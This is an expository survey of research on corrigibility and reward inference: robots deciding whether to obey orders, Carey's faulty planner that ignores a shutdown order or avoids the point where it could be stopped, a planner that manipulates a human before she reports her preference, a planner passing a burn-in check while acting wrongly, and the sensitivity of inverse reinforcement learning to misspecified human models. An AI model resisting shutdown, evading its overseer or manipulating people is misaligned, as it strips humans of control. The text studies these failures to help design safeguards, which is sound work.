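A robot that estimates θ by maximum likelihood is also inclined to follow the human's first order. After that order, its estimate is the θ that makes the order most probable, so it obeys if at least one θ would make the order the best choice. It therefore follows the first order if at least one robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. The proof requires a cap on the size of θ, because otherwise the estimate grows without limit. The Bayes-optimal robot may refuse a sensible first order if its prior favors a different action.

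### Missing and surplus features

Leaving out something the human cares about is a more serious error. Milli and colleagues simulated a human who chooses among 10 actions, each described by 10 features, with β = 2. They drew the features and the human's weights on them from standard normal distributions. Then they gave a maximum-likelihood robot too few features or too many.

When its model lacked features, the robot disobeyed more than it would have with the right model. Its autonomy advantage could turn negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that did whatever she ordered. A robot whose model had extra features obeyed more than it would have with the right one. It still had a positive advantage, which eventually reached the maximum because the robot could learn that the irrelevant features had no weight.

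An extreme case shows why the robot disobeys. Suppose it can see only one of the ten features. Under its model, the best of the ten actions must be the one with the most or the least of that feature, depending on the sign of the feature's weight. If the human orders any of the other eight, no weight can make her order the best choice. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake and overrides it, even when she chose well because of features it cannot see.

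Extra features have the opposite effect. The robot has more weights to adjust, so it can find preferences that would explain almost any order, including some that were mistakes. It obeys too readily at first, but corrects this as it receives more orders. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

The same advice would help the payment planner. If it kept separate accuracies for sound and faulty batches and the reviewer turned out to be equally good at both, the extra parameter would do little harm beyond slowing the planner's learning, since it would have two numbers to learn instead of one. But it is hard to know which parameters to add. A designer who thought of the time of day but not the type of batch would still have the original problem.

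### A test for missing features

A robot may be able to tell that its model lacks something. With the right features, a maximum-likelihood robot should follow almost every first order. Milli and colleagues turn this fact into a test:

1. For a fixed number of rounds, the *burn-in*, the robot does whatever the human orders.
2. For each of these orders, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action.
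3. If the share of matches is close to one, it starts acting on its own estimate of θ. Otherwise it goes on obeying for good.

The robot that sees only one feature would fail the test, because for most orders, no weight on that feature could make the ordered action the best one. In simulations with a burn-in of ten orders, robots that ran the test did better than robots that didn't when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test relies on a special property of maximum likelihood, and Milli and colleagues know of no equally simple test for the Bayes-optimal robot.

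They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience until the robots' models are more reliable. Later research on the first aim includes *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), which models a human leader and an agent that may override the leader's instructions. The paper notes that such an agent needs a sound model of what the human intends and knows.

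### A planner with a sign error

The burn-in test assumes that the rest of the robot works. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens when a programmer has made a mistake somewhere else. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games, and an *incorrigible* agent is one that resists correction.) He adapted the supervision model so that the planner's formula for turning θ into reward may be wrong.

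In his first game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The planner chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. In 10% of cases the programmer has made a sign error, so the planner calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. The planner doesn't consider that its formula could be wrong.

| | True value of risky action | Value according to faulty planner | Value of safe action |
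|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| θ = 1 | −50 | 54 | 1 |

A faulty planner takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because by its formula that action is better at both values of θ. When θ is 1, which happens in 5% of all cases, the action brings a reward of −50, so these cases contribute 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected value. Even if every other case brought the highest possible reward of 2, the expected value would be only 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so the game is not worth playing however the human gives orders.

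Carey then adds an off switch. After the planner has chosen the risky action but before the damage occurs, the human can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. The faulty planner still expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the order and the −2.5 remains.

The order fails because it gives the planner evidence about θ, while the planner's mistake is in the formula. The planner can become convinced that θ = 1, but because the formula has the wrong sign, that makes the risky action look even better. More orders would make the planner more certain of θ but no closer to stopping.

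The theorems on deference don't cover this planner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if a planner's beliefs about an action's value are correct, it gains by asking a rational human, and they left misspecified models to future work. Milli and colleagues' guarantee that inference is at least as good as obedience also requires a correct posterior over θ. If the reward formula is wrong, so is the posterior, and it need not improve with experience. Carey points out that a wrong prior can cause the same failure and that a wrong discount rate can cause similar ones.

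He compares this planner with one that has *built-in compliance*, meaning that its code makes it shut down when told to, whatever it has calculated. The human doesn't need to know in advance which kind of planner she has, because she can order the safe action first and, if the planner takes the risky one anyway, order it to shut down. A sound planner follows the first order and earns 1. A faulty planner ignores that order but shuts down when told to, so it earns 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

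Carey chose the numbers to make the point. If the sign error occurred in 1% of cases, the ruinous outcome would contribute only −0.25, and the game would be worth playing even without built-in compliance. The examples prove that a single mistake can make a planner ignore its overseer, but they include no estimate of how often programmers make such mistakes.

### How built-in compliance can fail

Built-in compliance works in this game because the planner cannot avoid the point at which the human can shut it down. In Carey's further games, the planner can avoid that point, and the code that makes it obey a shutdown order does not stop it from preventing the order. The faulty planner predicts that it would have to obey, so it completes the risky action by a route on which the human never gets the chance to give the order, and the result is again −2.5.

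Designers could try rewarding the planner for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes the faulty planner shut down when told to, but it makes the sound planner do the same even when that planner has useful work to do, so the game has no value.

A more careful proposal is *utility indifference*, which gives the planner exactly the utility it would have received by continuing, so that it has no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. In the version Carey tests, the outcome depends on trivial details. If bypassing the off switch yields slightly less utility than leaving it alone, the planner leaves it alone, and the human can win with the same orders as before. If bypassing it yields slightly more, for instance because the planner can use the switch's hardware for something else, the planner bypasses it. Keeping the planner precisely indifferent doesn't help either, because it then has no basis for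 choosing. Telling it to defer whenever it is indifferent would make it defer wherever shutdown is possible, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

Carey also objects to the burn-in test. Suppose the human orders the better of two actions in every round, but the planner's software represents both as a single action, and the planner always performs the worse one when it acts on its own. During the burn-in, the planner records that the human ordered this single action every time, as its model predicted. It passes the test and then performs the worse action forever, which means it will never shut down again if the better action was to shut down.

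The payment planner could pass a similar test. If it logged "approved after a quick look" and "approved after a full check" as the same verdict, its approval rate could match its model's prediction exactly even after the reviewer stopped checking altogether. A test can detect a missing feature only if the planner's records show a difference between what the model predicted and what the reviewer did.

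Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that overrides everything else in the system. The planner should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and some small incentive to keep it, even if the rest of its code contains serious errors. He thinks such a design is feasible within the framework of assistance games but does not supply one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, supported his research. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the results, argues that a system that learns its goals still needs extra safeguards against unintended failures.

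### Should deference depend on the planner's beliefs?

Researchers disagree, in light of these results, about where a planner's willingness to stop should come from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it comes from calibrated uncertainty about what the action is worth. Carey wants an off switch that works even when the planner's beliefs are badly mistaken, because that is when people are most likely to need it.

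The first approach lets the planner consult a competent reviewer and ignore a toddler. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that a shutdown request is itself evidence, since a person who urgently asks an agent to stop gives it a strong reason to think that continuing would be harmful. An agent that generally prefers to keep running may therefore still prefer to stop when asked, much as his dog wants to eat something it has found but drops it when told. He thinks an agent that cares about what people want will usually comply unless it is badly confused about what they want, and that anyone who predicts otherwise has to show why such confusion is likely.

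Carey's faulty planner cares about the human's reward and takes her order as evidence, but it draws the wrong conclusion from it. *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the difficulty more generally. An agent that is uncertain about its goals needs some formula for how those goals depend on its programmers, and the formula may be wrong in a way that the agent's probabilities don't cover. It could then learn everything the formula allows it to learn from the programmers and have no further use for their corrections.

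Defenders of the first approach can reply that this is a problem with the agent's prior. If the prior gives some probability to what people really want, an agent that has learned all it can should be right, and its overseers lose little when it stops asking. That reply is sound if the model leaves out nothing important. Carey doubts that designers could meet this condition, because reasoning over every possible world and set of values is intractable, and any practical system will rely on approximations.

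Deferring regardless of the planner's beliefs also leads to losses. Suppose half of the payment planner's reviewers are right 90% of the time, the other half flip a coin, and 20% of batches are faulty, as before. Asking a coin-flipper still loses 1 per batch and bypassing a good reviewer still loses 4.6, so a planner that always asks loses 0.5 on average. A planner that relies on its own judgement of the reviewers, and misjudges a share *q* of each group, loses 2.8*q*. Always asking is therefore better if the planner misjudges more than about 18% of reviewers. With higher stakes, as in Carey's games, always asking can be better even if the planner misjudges a much smaller share.

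Thorstad describes a similar drawback, which he calls a *safety tax*, in a method that trains agents to be neutral about how long they keep running. In a small grid world, an agent can collect coins for two steps, or press a button that delays shutdown by three steps to collect more. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring, so there is no upper limit on what it can lose. This is a fair criticism of neutrality, but it applies less directly to Carey's module, which would stop the planner only when somebody told it to.

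It may also make sense to treat deference as a matter of degree. An assistant that asked permission before every keystroke would meet the strictest definition but be useless. A more sensible aim is an assistant that asks when it is unsure and stops when explicitly told to. In the off-switch game, extra rounds, human error and a penalty for asking can each break strict deference, but the planners in those variants mostly pause or look for another plan, and seldom go ahead with the one the human has just rejected.

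Some of these failures are also easy to repair. The payment planner, for example, would keep asking if a refusal blocked only one batch and didn't end its work. If the human can answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" or "switch off", she can reject one plan without ruling out the next, so the planner can infer from an order to switch off that she wants none of its plans. Benavoli and colleagues raise the possibility that designers could use what they know about people's preferences to choose priors that favour deference. The middle position still depends on the planner's uncertainty being roughly calibrated, so it offers little protection against a sign error.

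### Conditions for stopping at the right time

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give exact definitions for both approaches. A planner is *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever stopping is better than continuing, judged by the information the human has. It may do this without waiting for her to ask. They prove that a planner in an assistance game is shutdown aligned if four conditions hold:

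- It can tell from its observations exactly what the human values.
- Its own decision determines whether it shuts down.
- The human never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better.
- It knows everything the human has observed.

The first condition fails when the planner's model omits something the overseer cares about, and the last fails in most real organisations. The conditions are sufficient and may not all be necessary, but Carey and Everitt note that they hold only in restricted circumstances.

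The alternative is a *shutdown instructable* planner, which has three properties. It is obedient, so it shuts down whenever the human asks. It ensures that she is vigilant, meaning that she asks whenever stopping is better given what she knows. And it is cautious, so shutting it down does no harm on average. Without caution, a planner could make itself so indispensable that nobody would dare to switch it off. The human's expected utility from a shutdown instructable planner is never negative. Obedience alone does not guarantee this. The reviewer who catches only 10% of faulty batches is not vigilant, and a planner that obeys her loses 1.24 per batch.

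Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable planner is also shutdown aligned. The reverse requires further conditions, one of which is that the planner must still assign some probability to stopping being better whenever the human asks for shutdown or fails to ask when she should. An instructable planner also continues to serve the human if her wishes change, as long as she remains vigilant. A planner that is aligned but not instructable may not, because it acts on its own estimate of what she wants and may disregard what she says.

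One of their examples shows how harmful that reading can be. A human has one of three preferences and reports it to a planner, which then picks one of three actions. The planner can manipulate her before she reports. In one model of the human, manipulation shifts her report by one place in a predictable way, so the planner can still work out her preference. In the other, manipulation doesn't affect her report. A planner that considers one model more probable manipulates her and uses that model to interpret her report. It gets a reward of more than 2/3 if that model is right and −2/3 if the other one is. A planner that doesn't manipulate her and does what she says gets 2/3 whichever model is right.

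Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that meets their stricter standard by maximising reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. But vigilance and caution depend on what the human really values, so a designer who could specify them exactly could also program the planner to pursue those values directly. In practice, designers would need approximations, such as training the planner to explain the consequences of its plans or to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

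## How far can a small error in the human model distort what the planner thinks people want?

Carey and Everitt's first condition for stopping at the right time was that the planner can tell what the human values. In practice a planner usually has to infer this from what people do. The standard method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of the actions *a<sub>i</sub>* that someone took in situations *s<sub>i</sub>*, and looks for a reward function *R* that would explain them. In the Bayesian version that Steinhardt and Evans describe,

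$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

The last factor is the human model. Nobody can observe a reward function directly, so the planner uses this model to infer what people want, and an error in the model carries over into the planner's goals.

The payment reviewer approves 98% of sound batches and 90% of faulty ones because she hardly looks at them. A faulty batch is worth −30 to her. A planner that models her as noisily rational with β = 5 would solve the approval formula for utility and get 5 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about +11, for a faulty batch. It would conclude that she likes faulty batches, though less than sound ones (+19), and would have no reason to hold any batch back. A different β would change the size of these numbers but not their sign.

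### Telling wishes from mistakes

The planner could also have attributed the approvals to carelessness in someone who hates faulty payments. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether behaviour alone can show which explanation is right. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is a reward function and *p* is a decision rule (which they call a "planner") that turns any reward function into behaviour, biases included. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

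Even this observer can't identify *R*, because the person could be following a decision rule that produces the same behaviour whatever *R* is. Every reward function therefore remains possible. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, under at least one of these functions its regret (the shortfall from the best available result) is at least half the maximum possible.

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and find that three absurd pairs are among the simplest:

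- The person wants nothing, and her decision rule is just to behave as she does.
- The person is perfectly rational, and *R* is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.
- The person always picks the action she likes least, and *R* is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.

A short program can build each of these pairs from a description of the behaviour. Any pair that explains the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than these. In a talk on the result, Armstrong noted that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which would mean that everyone always makes the best decision they could.

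We can also flip the sign of every reward in the correct pair and change the decision rule so that it seeks low rewards instead of high ones. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer. The careless reviewer who dislikes faulty payments is now modelled as liking them and disliking sound ones, but tending to choose against her own wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to include the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account would have to include the size of each effect. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions, so an account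 of someone's biases involves choices that her behaviour does not determine.

This part of the argument is easier to attack. If people act by applying a flawed decision rule to their wishes, then the correct pair of rule and wishes may be the shortest description of their behaviour, even if that pair is complex. The argument may also prove too much, because it seems to apply to physics as well, where simplicity seems to work well. Physicists divide what they observe into laws and initial conditions, and this also allows absurd pairs, such as an empty universe with a law that lists every event.

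*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why the two cases might differ. If two physical theories always make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability, but either will do for making predictions. Two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can still recommend opposite actions to a planner trying to serve the person. The objections also don't rule out the mirror image. A program that looks for the largest number is as short as one that looks for the smallest, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer the correct pair.

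People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs, not learned from observing behaviour, about what counts as a plausible wish or a reasonable decision. A planner also needs some of these assumptions. One is noisy rationality, which is enough to rule out the mirror image.

### Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality

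Steinhardt and Evans simulated a planner that infers how much someone cares about finishing a tedious task. She has nine days, the work lowers her utility by 1, and she does it on the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or never, because waiting only lowers the reward. After six days without her doing it, a model that assumes rational choice with random noise gives a very high probability that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she finishes after all, the model explains the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give extra weight to the immediate future, never gives a high probability that she doesn't care.

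Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the harm from such wrong assumptions with the harm from irrationality itself. They used simulated humans, because nobody can check an inference against a real person's true reward function. They started with the equation a rational agent uses to value its options and changed one part at a time to create humans who were noisy, short-sighted, overoptimistic or loss-averse, among other things. They scored the planner by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true reward function, so a lower score is better.

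When the planner knew exactly how the human was irrational, the irrationality often helped it learn. Chan and colleagues generated 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. With enough observations, every type of bias except the one that included loss aversion had some setting at which the planner learned more than from a perfectly rational human.

This can happen because a rational person may act the same way whatever she wants. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a planner that had learned nothing would have a log loss of about 1.386:

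| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four reward functions, so the planner learned almost nothing about what the driver wanted. The more short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged.

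In a small gridworld, a human's short-sightedness can either help a planner infer what she wants or mislead it. A rational human takes a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 1 or 0. A human who looks only five steps ahead goes for the nearer reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so a planner that knows she is short-sighted can tell the two cases apart. In another case, a human who looks four or fewer steps ahead can't see the larger reward. A planner that assumes she is noisily rational takes her choice of the smaller reward as evidence that it is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

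In both the random environments and the driving task, wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more harm than the differences between one bias and another. The planner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the human's behaviour and kept its prior. But assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength often gave better results than assuming noisy rationality, as did confusing one form of short-sightedness (a fixed horizon) with another (steep discounting). Each simulated human had a single bias, whereas real people combine several.

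### When a nearly correct model is good enough

A planner that chooses its model by how well it predicts behaviour may still be wrong about what people want. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99% of her actions. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but small errors in its details might bring it below 99%, and the planner would then choose the wrong model. More detailed observation might reveal the goal, but Steinhardt and Evans caution that models closer to the underlying mechanism don't always predict better. For example, the models that best predicted the next word in a text for a long time ignored the tree structure of grammar.

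In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct human model guarantees a nearly correct reward. In their setting, the planner estimates the reward function's parameters, θ, by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the human model by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero if the model gives every action its true probability. A model that gives a fair coin a 99% chance of landing heads has a divergence of about 1.6.

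An arbitrarily small error in the human model can badly distort the reward the planner infers. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions from a continuous range, there is a possible human whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every situation, but for whom the planner's squared error in the reward parameter θ is more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are also the ones this human is most likely to take, so the error is not simply due to an unlucky sample.

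In a simplified version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers if θ is near 0 and high ones if θ is near 1. The planner assumes she is noisily rational. This is correct except that if θ is below 0.001, she is about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval just below 1. The planner sees her pick a number in that interval and concludes that θ is about 1, when it is about 0.

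If the interval is a trillionth wide, these picks make up only about 0.06% of her choices, so the model is wrong about very little and the planner would rarely see such a pick. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice because the construction puts the bias on exactly the actions the planner happens to observe.

Their second result gives a guarantee. Let θ* be the true parameters, θ̃ the inferred ones, and *D* the divergence at θ*, averaged over the situations the person actually encounters. Then

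$$E\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

This guarantee requires *strong log-concavity*. As θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability has to curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least *c*, so it can have only one peak. The guarantee also assumes that a single θ fits the behaviour best.

With unlimited data, the planner chooses θ̃ to minimize the divergence, so the divergence at θ̃ is between 0 and *D*. Because of the curvature, going from θ̃ to θ* raises the divergence by at least (*c*/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². This rise can't be more than *D*, which gives the bound ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ 2*D*/*c*.

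The guarantee is weak when *c* is small. Suppose a payment reviewer with β = 5 values a faulty batch at −30, and the planner considers values from −30 to +30. The planner's model predicts that she approves 0.25% of faulty batches. If she approves 1% because she sometimes clicks the wrong button, the planner infers a value of −23. In this example *c* is about 0.0001, and the theorem would allow an error of up to 11.5.

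Strong log-concavity can also fail in simple settings. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They prove that *D* is at most proportional to the size of the bias when humans are short-sighted or have false beliefs about how their environment works, but the constants are large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and a human whose discount factor is 0.89 when the planner assumes 0.9, their formula allows a divergence as large as 3.6.

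The errors in their experiments were milder. In three small gridworlds, the planner inferred the value of reaching a goal from humans who underestimated a 30% chance of slipping or discounted the future too steeply. The true value was 3, and the planner considered 64 values from 1 to 4. In the game Lunar Lander, it inferred the position of a landing pad from 10,000 observations of simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

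Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these flights, then moved the planner's human model step by step from a near-optimal pilot towards the imitation. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model improved, and no small error in the model led to a large error in the inferred reward. Experiments with simulated biases showed the same pattern. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is narrow because in every experiment the planner had to infer only one number and already knew what it stood for.

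### A stricter test

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring the error by the squared difference between reward functions. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the function a great deal but doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. A function with very small rewards is close to its own negative, yet optimizing the two leads to opposite behaviour.

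They use a measure called the STARC distance, which takes three steps:

1. Remove the parts of each reward function that don't affect how it ranks policies. For example, a bonus now that a later penalty exactly cancels after discounting makes no difference to the ranking. Nor does moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.
2. Scale what remains of each function to length 1.
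3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

Two reward functions have distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, and distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance guarantees that optimising one function instead of the other loses little.

Skalse and Abate call a human model *robust* to an error, within a tolerance ε, if every reward function that the planner could infer is within ε of the true one. The same must hold when the model is correct, and the model must allow for every behaviour the real human could show. They prove that the noisily rational model is robust to an error only if the real human acts exactly like a noisily rational person whose reward function is within ε of the real human's.

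A wrong noise level β passes this test, however large the error, much as Milli and colleagues found for robots that use maximum likelihood. A wrong discount factor, or a wrong model of how the environment responds to actions, fails for every tolerance below 0.5, even if the error is tiny. Both failures occur when humans are modeled as optimal or noisily rational, and also under *maximum causal entropy*, a related model in which people trade off reward against the randomness of their actions.

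Suppose the planner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the overseer actually uses 0.89. Any reward function can be changed by adding 900 at one step of a route and subtracting 1,000 at the next. At 0.9 the changes cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the planner's model predicts the same behaviour with or without them. At 0.89 they make the route worth 10 more, so an overseer who would otherwise prefer another route by 5 would now prefer this one. Making both changes a hundred times larger would raise the difference from 10 to 1,000, so bringing the discount factors closer together doesn't remove the problem.

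A similar problem arises if the planner is wrong about the environment. Suppose the ground is slippery, so that someone who tries to step right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives +1 for each of these movements. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and +2 for either diagonal. Both average +1, so nobody can tell them apart by watching a person try to step right on slippery ground. On firm ground, the person always moves straight right, which earns +1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

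Skalse and Abate also prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward is robust to every small change in behaviour. A noisily rational person with very weak preferences behaves almost the same as someone with equally weak but opposite preferences, because both act almost at random. Restricting reward functions to a fixed size doesn't help, because almost all of that size can come from parts of the function that don't affect the ranking.

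### Why the two verdicts differ

According to Hong and colleagues, a slightly wrong discount factor can do only limited damage, but Skalse and Abate find that it can ruin the inference. Both results can hold because they answer different questions:

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | squared difference in parameters | difference in how the functions rank policies |
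| Candidate reward functions | a family with a single best fit | potentially every reward function |
| What the guarantee must cover | the average error for one true reward | every true reward and every function that fits |

In the Lunar Lander experiment, the candidate reward functions differ only in the position of the landing pad. None of them adds 900 to the reward at one step and subtracts 1,000 from the reward at the next, so the planner cannot infer one that does.

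Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether strong log-concavity is typical. They acknowledge that their definition concerns the worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough for a model to fail, even if the planner would infer most people's wishes accurately. They also suggest that a shorter list of candidate reward functions might avoid some of the failures, provided it still includes the true one.

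The simulations by Chan and colleagues fit this explanation. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often good enough when the planner had only 64 reward functions to choose from. Small errors in the human model are therefore less dangerous if designers know roughly what form people's wishes take. But a small set of candidates can easily leave out the true reward function, as it did for the robots with missing features in the work of Milli and colleagues.

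### Options the overseer never had

A planner can also be wrong about the options an overseer had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She never notices the cheaper bag, which contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

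Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four gridworlds where a human demonstrates a route that may cross lava. They gave the planner a list of the routes that the human supposedly could have shown, and varied how this list differed from the real one. Regret is the reward lost compared with a planner that has the correct list, so a negative figure means the error helped. The "best route" is the best one on either list, and each row covers 24 cases:

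| Could the human show the best route? | Planner's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| yes | too short | 0.04 |
| yes | too long | −0.04 |
| yes | some routes missing, some wrongly added | −0.001 |
| no | too long | 0.23 |
| no | some routes missing, some wrongly added | 2.06 |

The first two rows are exact opposites because, if the human would choose the same route from either list, swapping the real list and the planner's list turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely. The median regret was also zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the planner did.

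The last row includes cases that lost as much as 24.7. In one example, the human can show only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The planner's list of routes she could show leaves out the one she rejected and includes shorter routes with less lava. Her choice is the worst on that list, so the planner infers that she likes long routes and lava, when she actually dislikes both.

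A smaller mismatch can also be harmful. In another experiment, the human considered only routes that ended at the goal, because she thought a route should end there. She therefore never considered a route that avoided the lava completely. The planner assumed she had considered and rejected it, and lost 0.67 as a result.

The payment planner could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose its model assumes that the reviewer can approve a faulty batch, refuse it or send it back for repair, but her screen offers only the first two options. The planner initially assigns equal probability to a repaired batch being worth +8 or −8 to her, and models her as noisily rational with β = 5. Each time she refuses a faulty batch, the planner's odds that she dislikes repaired batches rise about fivefold. After three refusals, it assigns 99% probability to her disliking them, although she would have chosen repair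 if she could. With the correct list of options, her refusals would not have changed those odds.

Freedman and colleagues suggest making the planner's list too long rather than too short, because this makes the worst type of error less likely. This would not help the payment planner, whose list is already too long. They also propose that a planner check its list with the human when a choice looks implausible. Here, one question about the repair option would be enough to correct the mistake.

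## Does watching the overseers correct a wrong model?

A planner that misjudges its overseers may correct its mistake by watching them. This works if its prior gives the true model of them some probability and if what it sees depends on which candidate model is true. Suppose the payment planner thinks its reviewer is either careful (*r* = 0.9) or a coin-flipper (*r* = 0.5), with equal probability, and reads an audited record of past verdicts. Each right verdict multiplies the odds of a careful reviewer by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After 18 right verdicts out of 20, the odds are about 1,600 to 1. A planner that started at 10 to 1 against a careful reviewer would need only about six more verdicts to reach the same odds.

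### When every candidate is wrong

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that even when the truth is not among the candidates, the posterior still narrows to a fixed set of them as data accumulate, under certain conditions. These are the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this result to much larger models.

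Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short argument for why the closest candidate wins. Let *K*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub> be the divergences of two candidates θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> from the truth. Each observation shifts the logarithm of the odds between them, and the average shift approaches the difference between the divergences. After *t* observations,

$$\ln\frac{P(\theta_1\mid\text{data})}{P(\theta_2\mid\text{data})} \approx \ln\frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)} + t\,(K_2-K_1)$$

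Suppose the reviewer is right 70% of the time. The divergence is 0.154 for the careful candidate and 0.082 for the coin-flipper. If 140 of 200 verdicts are right, the planner's odds favor the coin-flipper over the careful candidate by about 1.6 million to one. The planner therefore sends every batch without asking and loses 1.8 per batch, because asking this reviewer is worth 3.8.

Berk also showed that the posterior may never converge. If the reviewer's accuracy is about 0.732, both candidates fit equally well, and the odds between them keep fluctuating. After 400 verdicts, the planner has about an 81% chance of assigning more than 99% probability to one candidate. With enough further verdicts, it will assign the same probability to the other.

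Allowing every value of *r* solves this problem only if a single accuracy is the right kind of description. Asking the lenient reviewer from earlier, who misses most faulty batches, is worth −1.24 when 30% of batches are faulty. A planner that assumes one accuracy for all batches converges on *r* = 0.716, and its 95% range for the value of asking narrows around the wrong number:

| Audited verdicts | Planner's range for the value of asking |
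|---|---|
| 100 | 1.04 to 3.87 |
| 1,000 | 2.01 to 2.90 |
| 10,000 | 2.31 to 2.60 |

Bayes' rule only compares the candidate models with one another, so it doesn't show when all of them fit badly. Even then, their posterior probabilities add up to one.

A wrong model can still lead to the right choice. Esponda and Pouzo compare two workers who misunderstand a progressive income tax. One thinks tax is a fixed proportion of income. She learns the average rate, mistakes it for the rate on extra earnings, and works more than is best for her. The other thinks tax rises with income along a straight line. She is also wrong, but she learns the correct average rate on extra earnings at her own income, so she chooses the best level of effort.

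### A planner sees only what its choices reveal

So far, the planner could see the reviewer's verdicts regardless of its actions. If it sees a verdict only when it asks for one, its belief about the reviewer also determines whether it asks, and therefore how much it learns about the reviewer.

In the earlier example, the reviewer is either careful or confused, a confused reviewer is right 30% of the time, and an audit follows each verdict. If the planner gives the careful reviewer a 40% chance, the average accuracy is 0.54. That is below the threshold of 4/7, so sending is better than asking, with a value of 2 against 1.56. A short-sighted planner, which considers only the current batch, sends it without asking. It sees no verdict, so its belief stays the same and it sends the next batch too. If the reviewer is careful, the planner gets 4.6 less on every batch than it would by asking, for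 as long as it runs.

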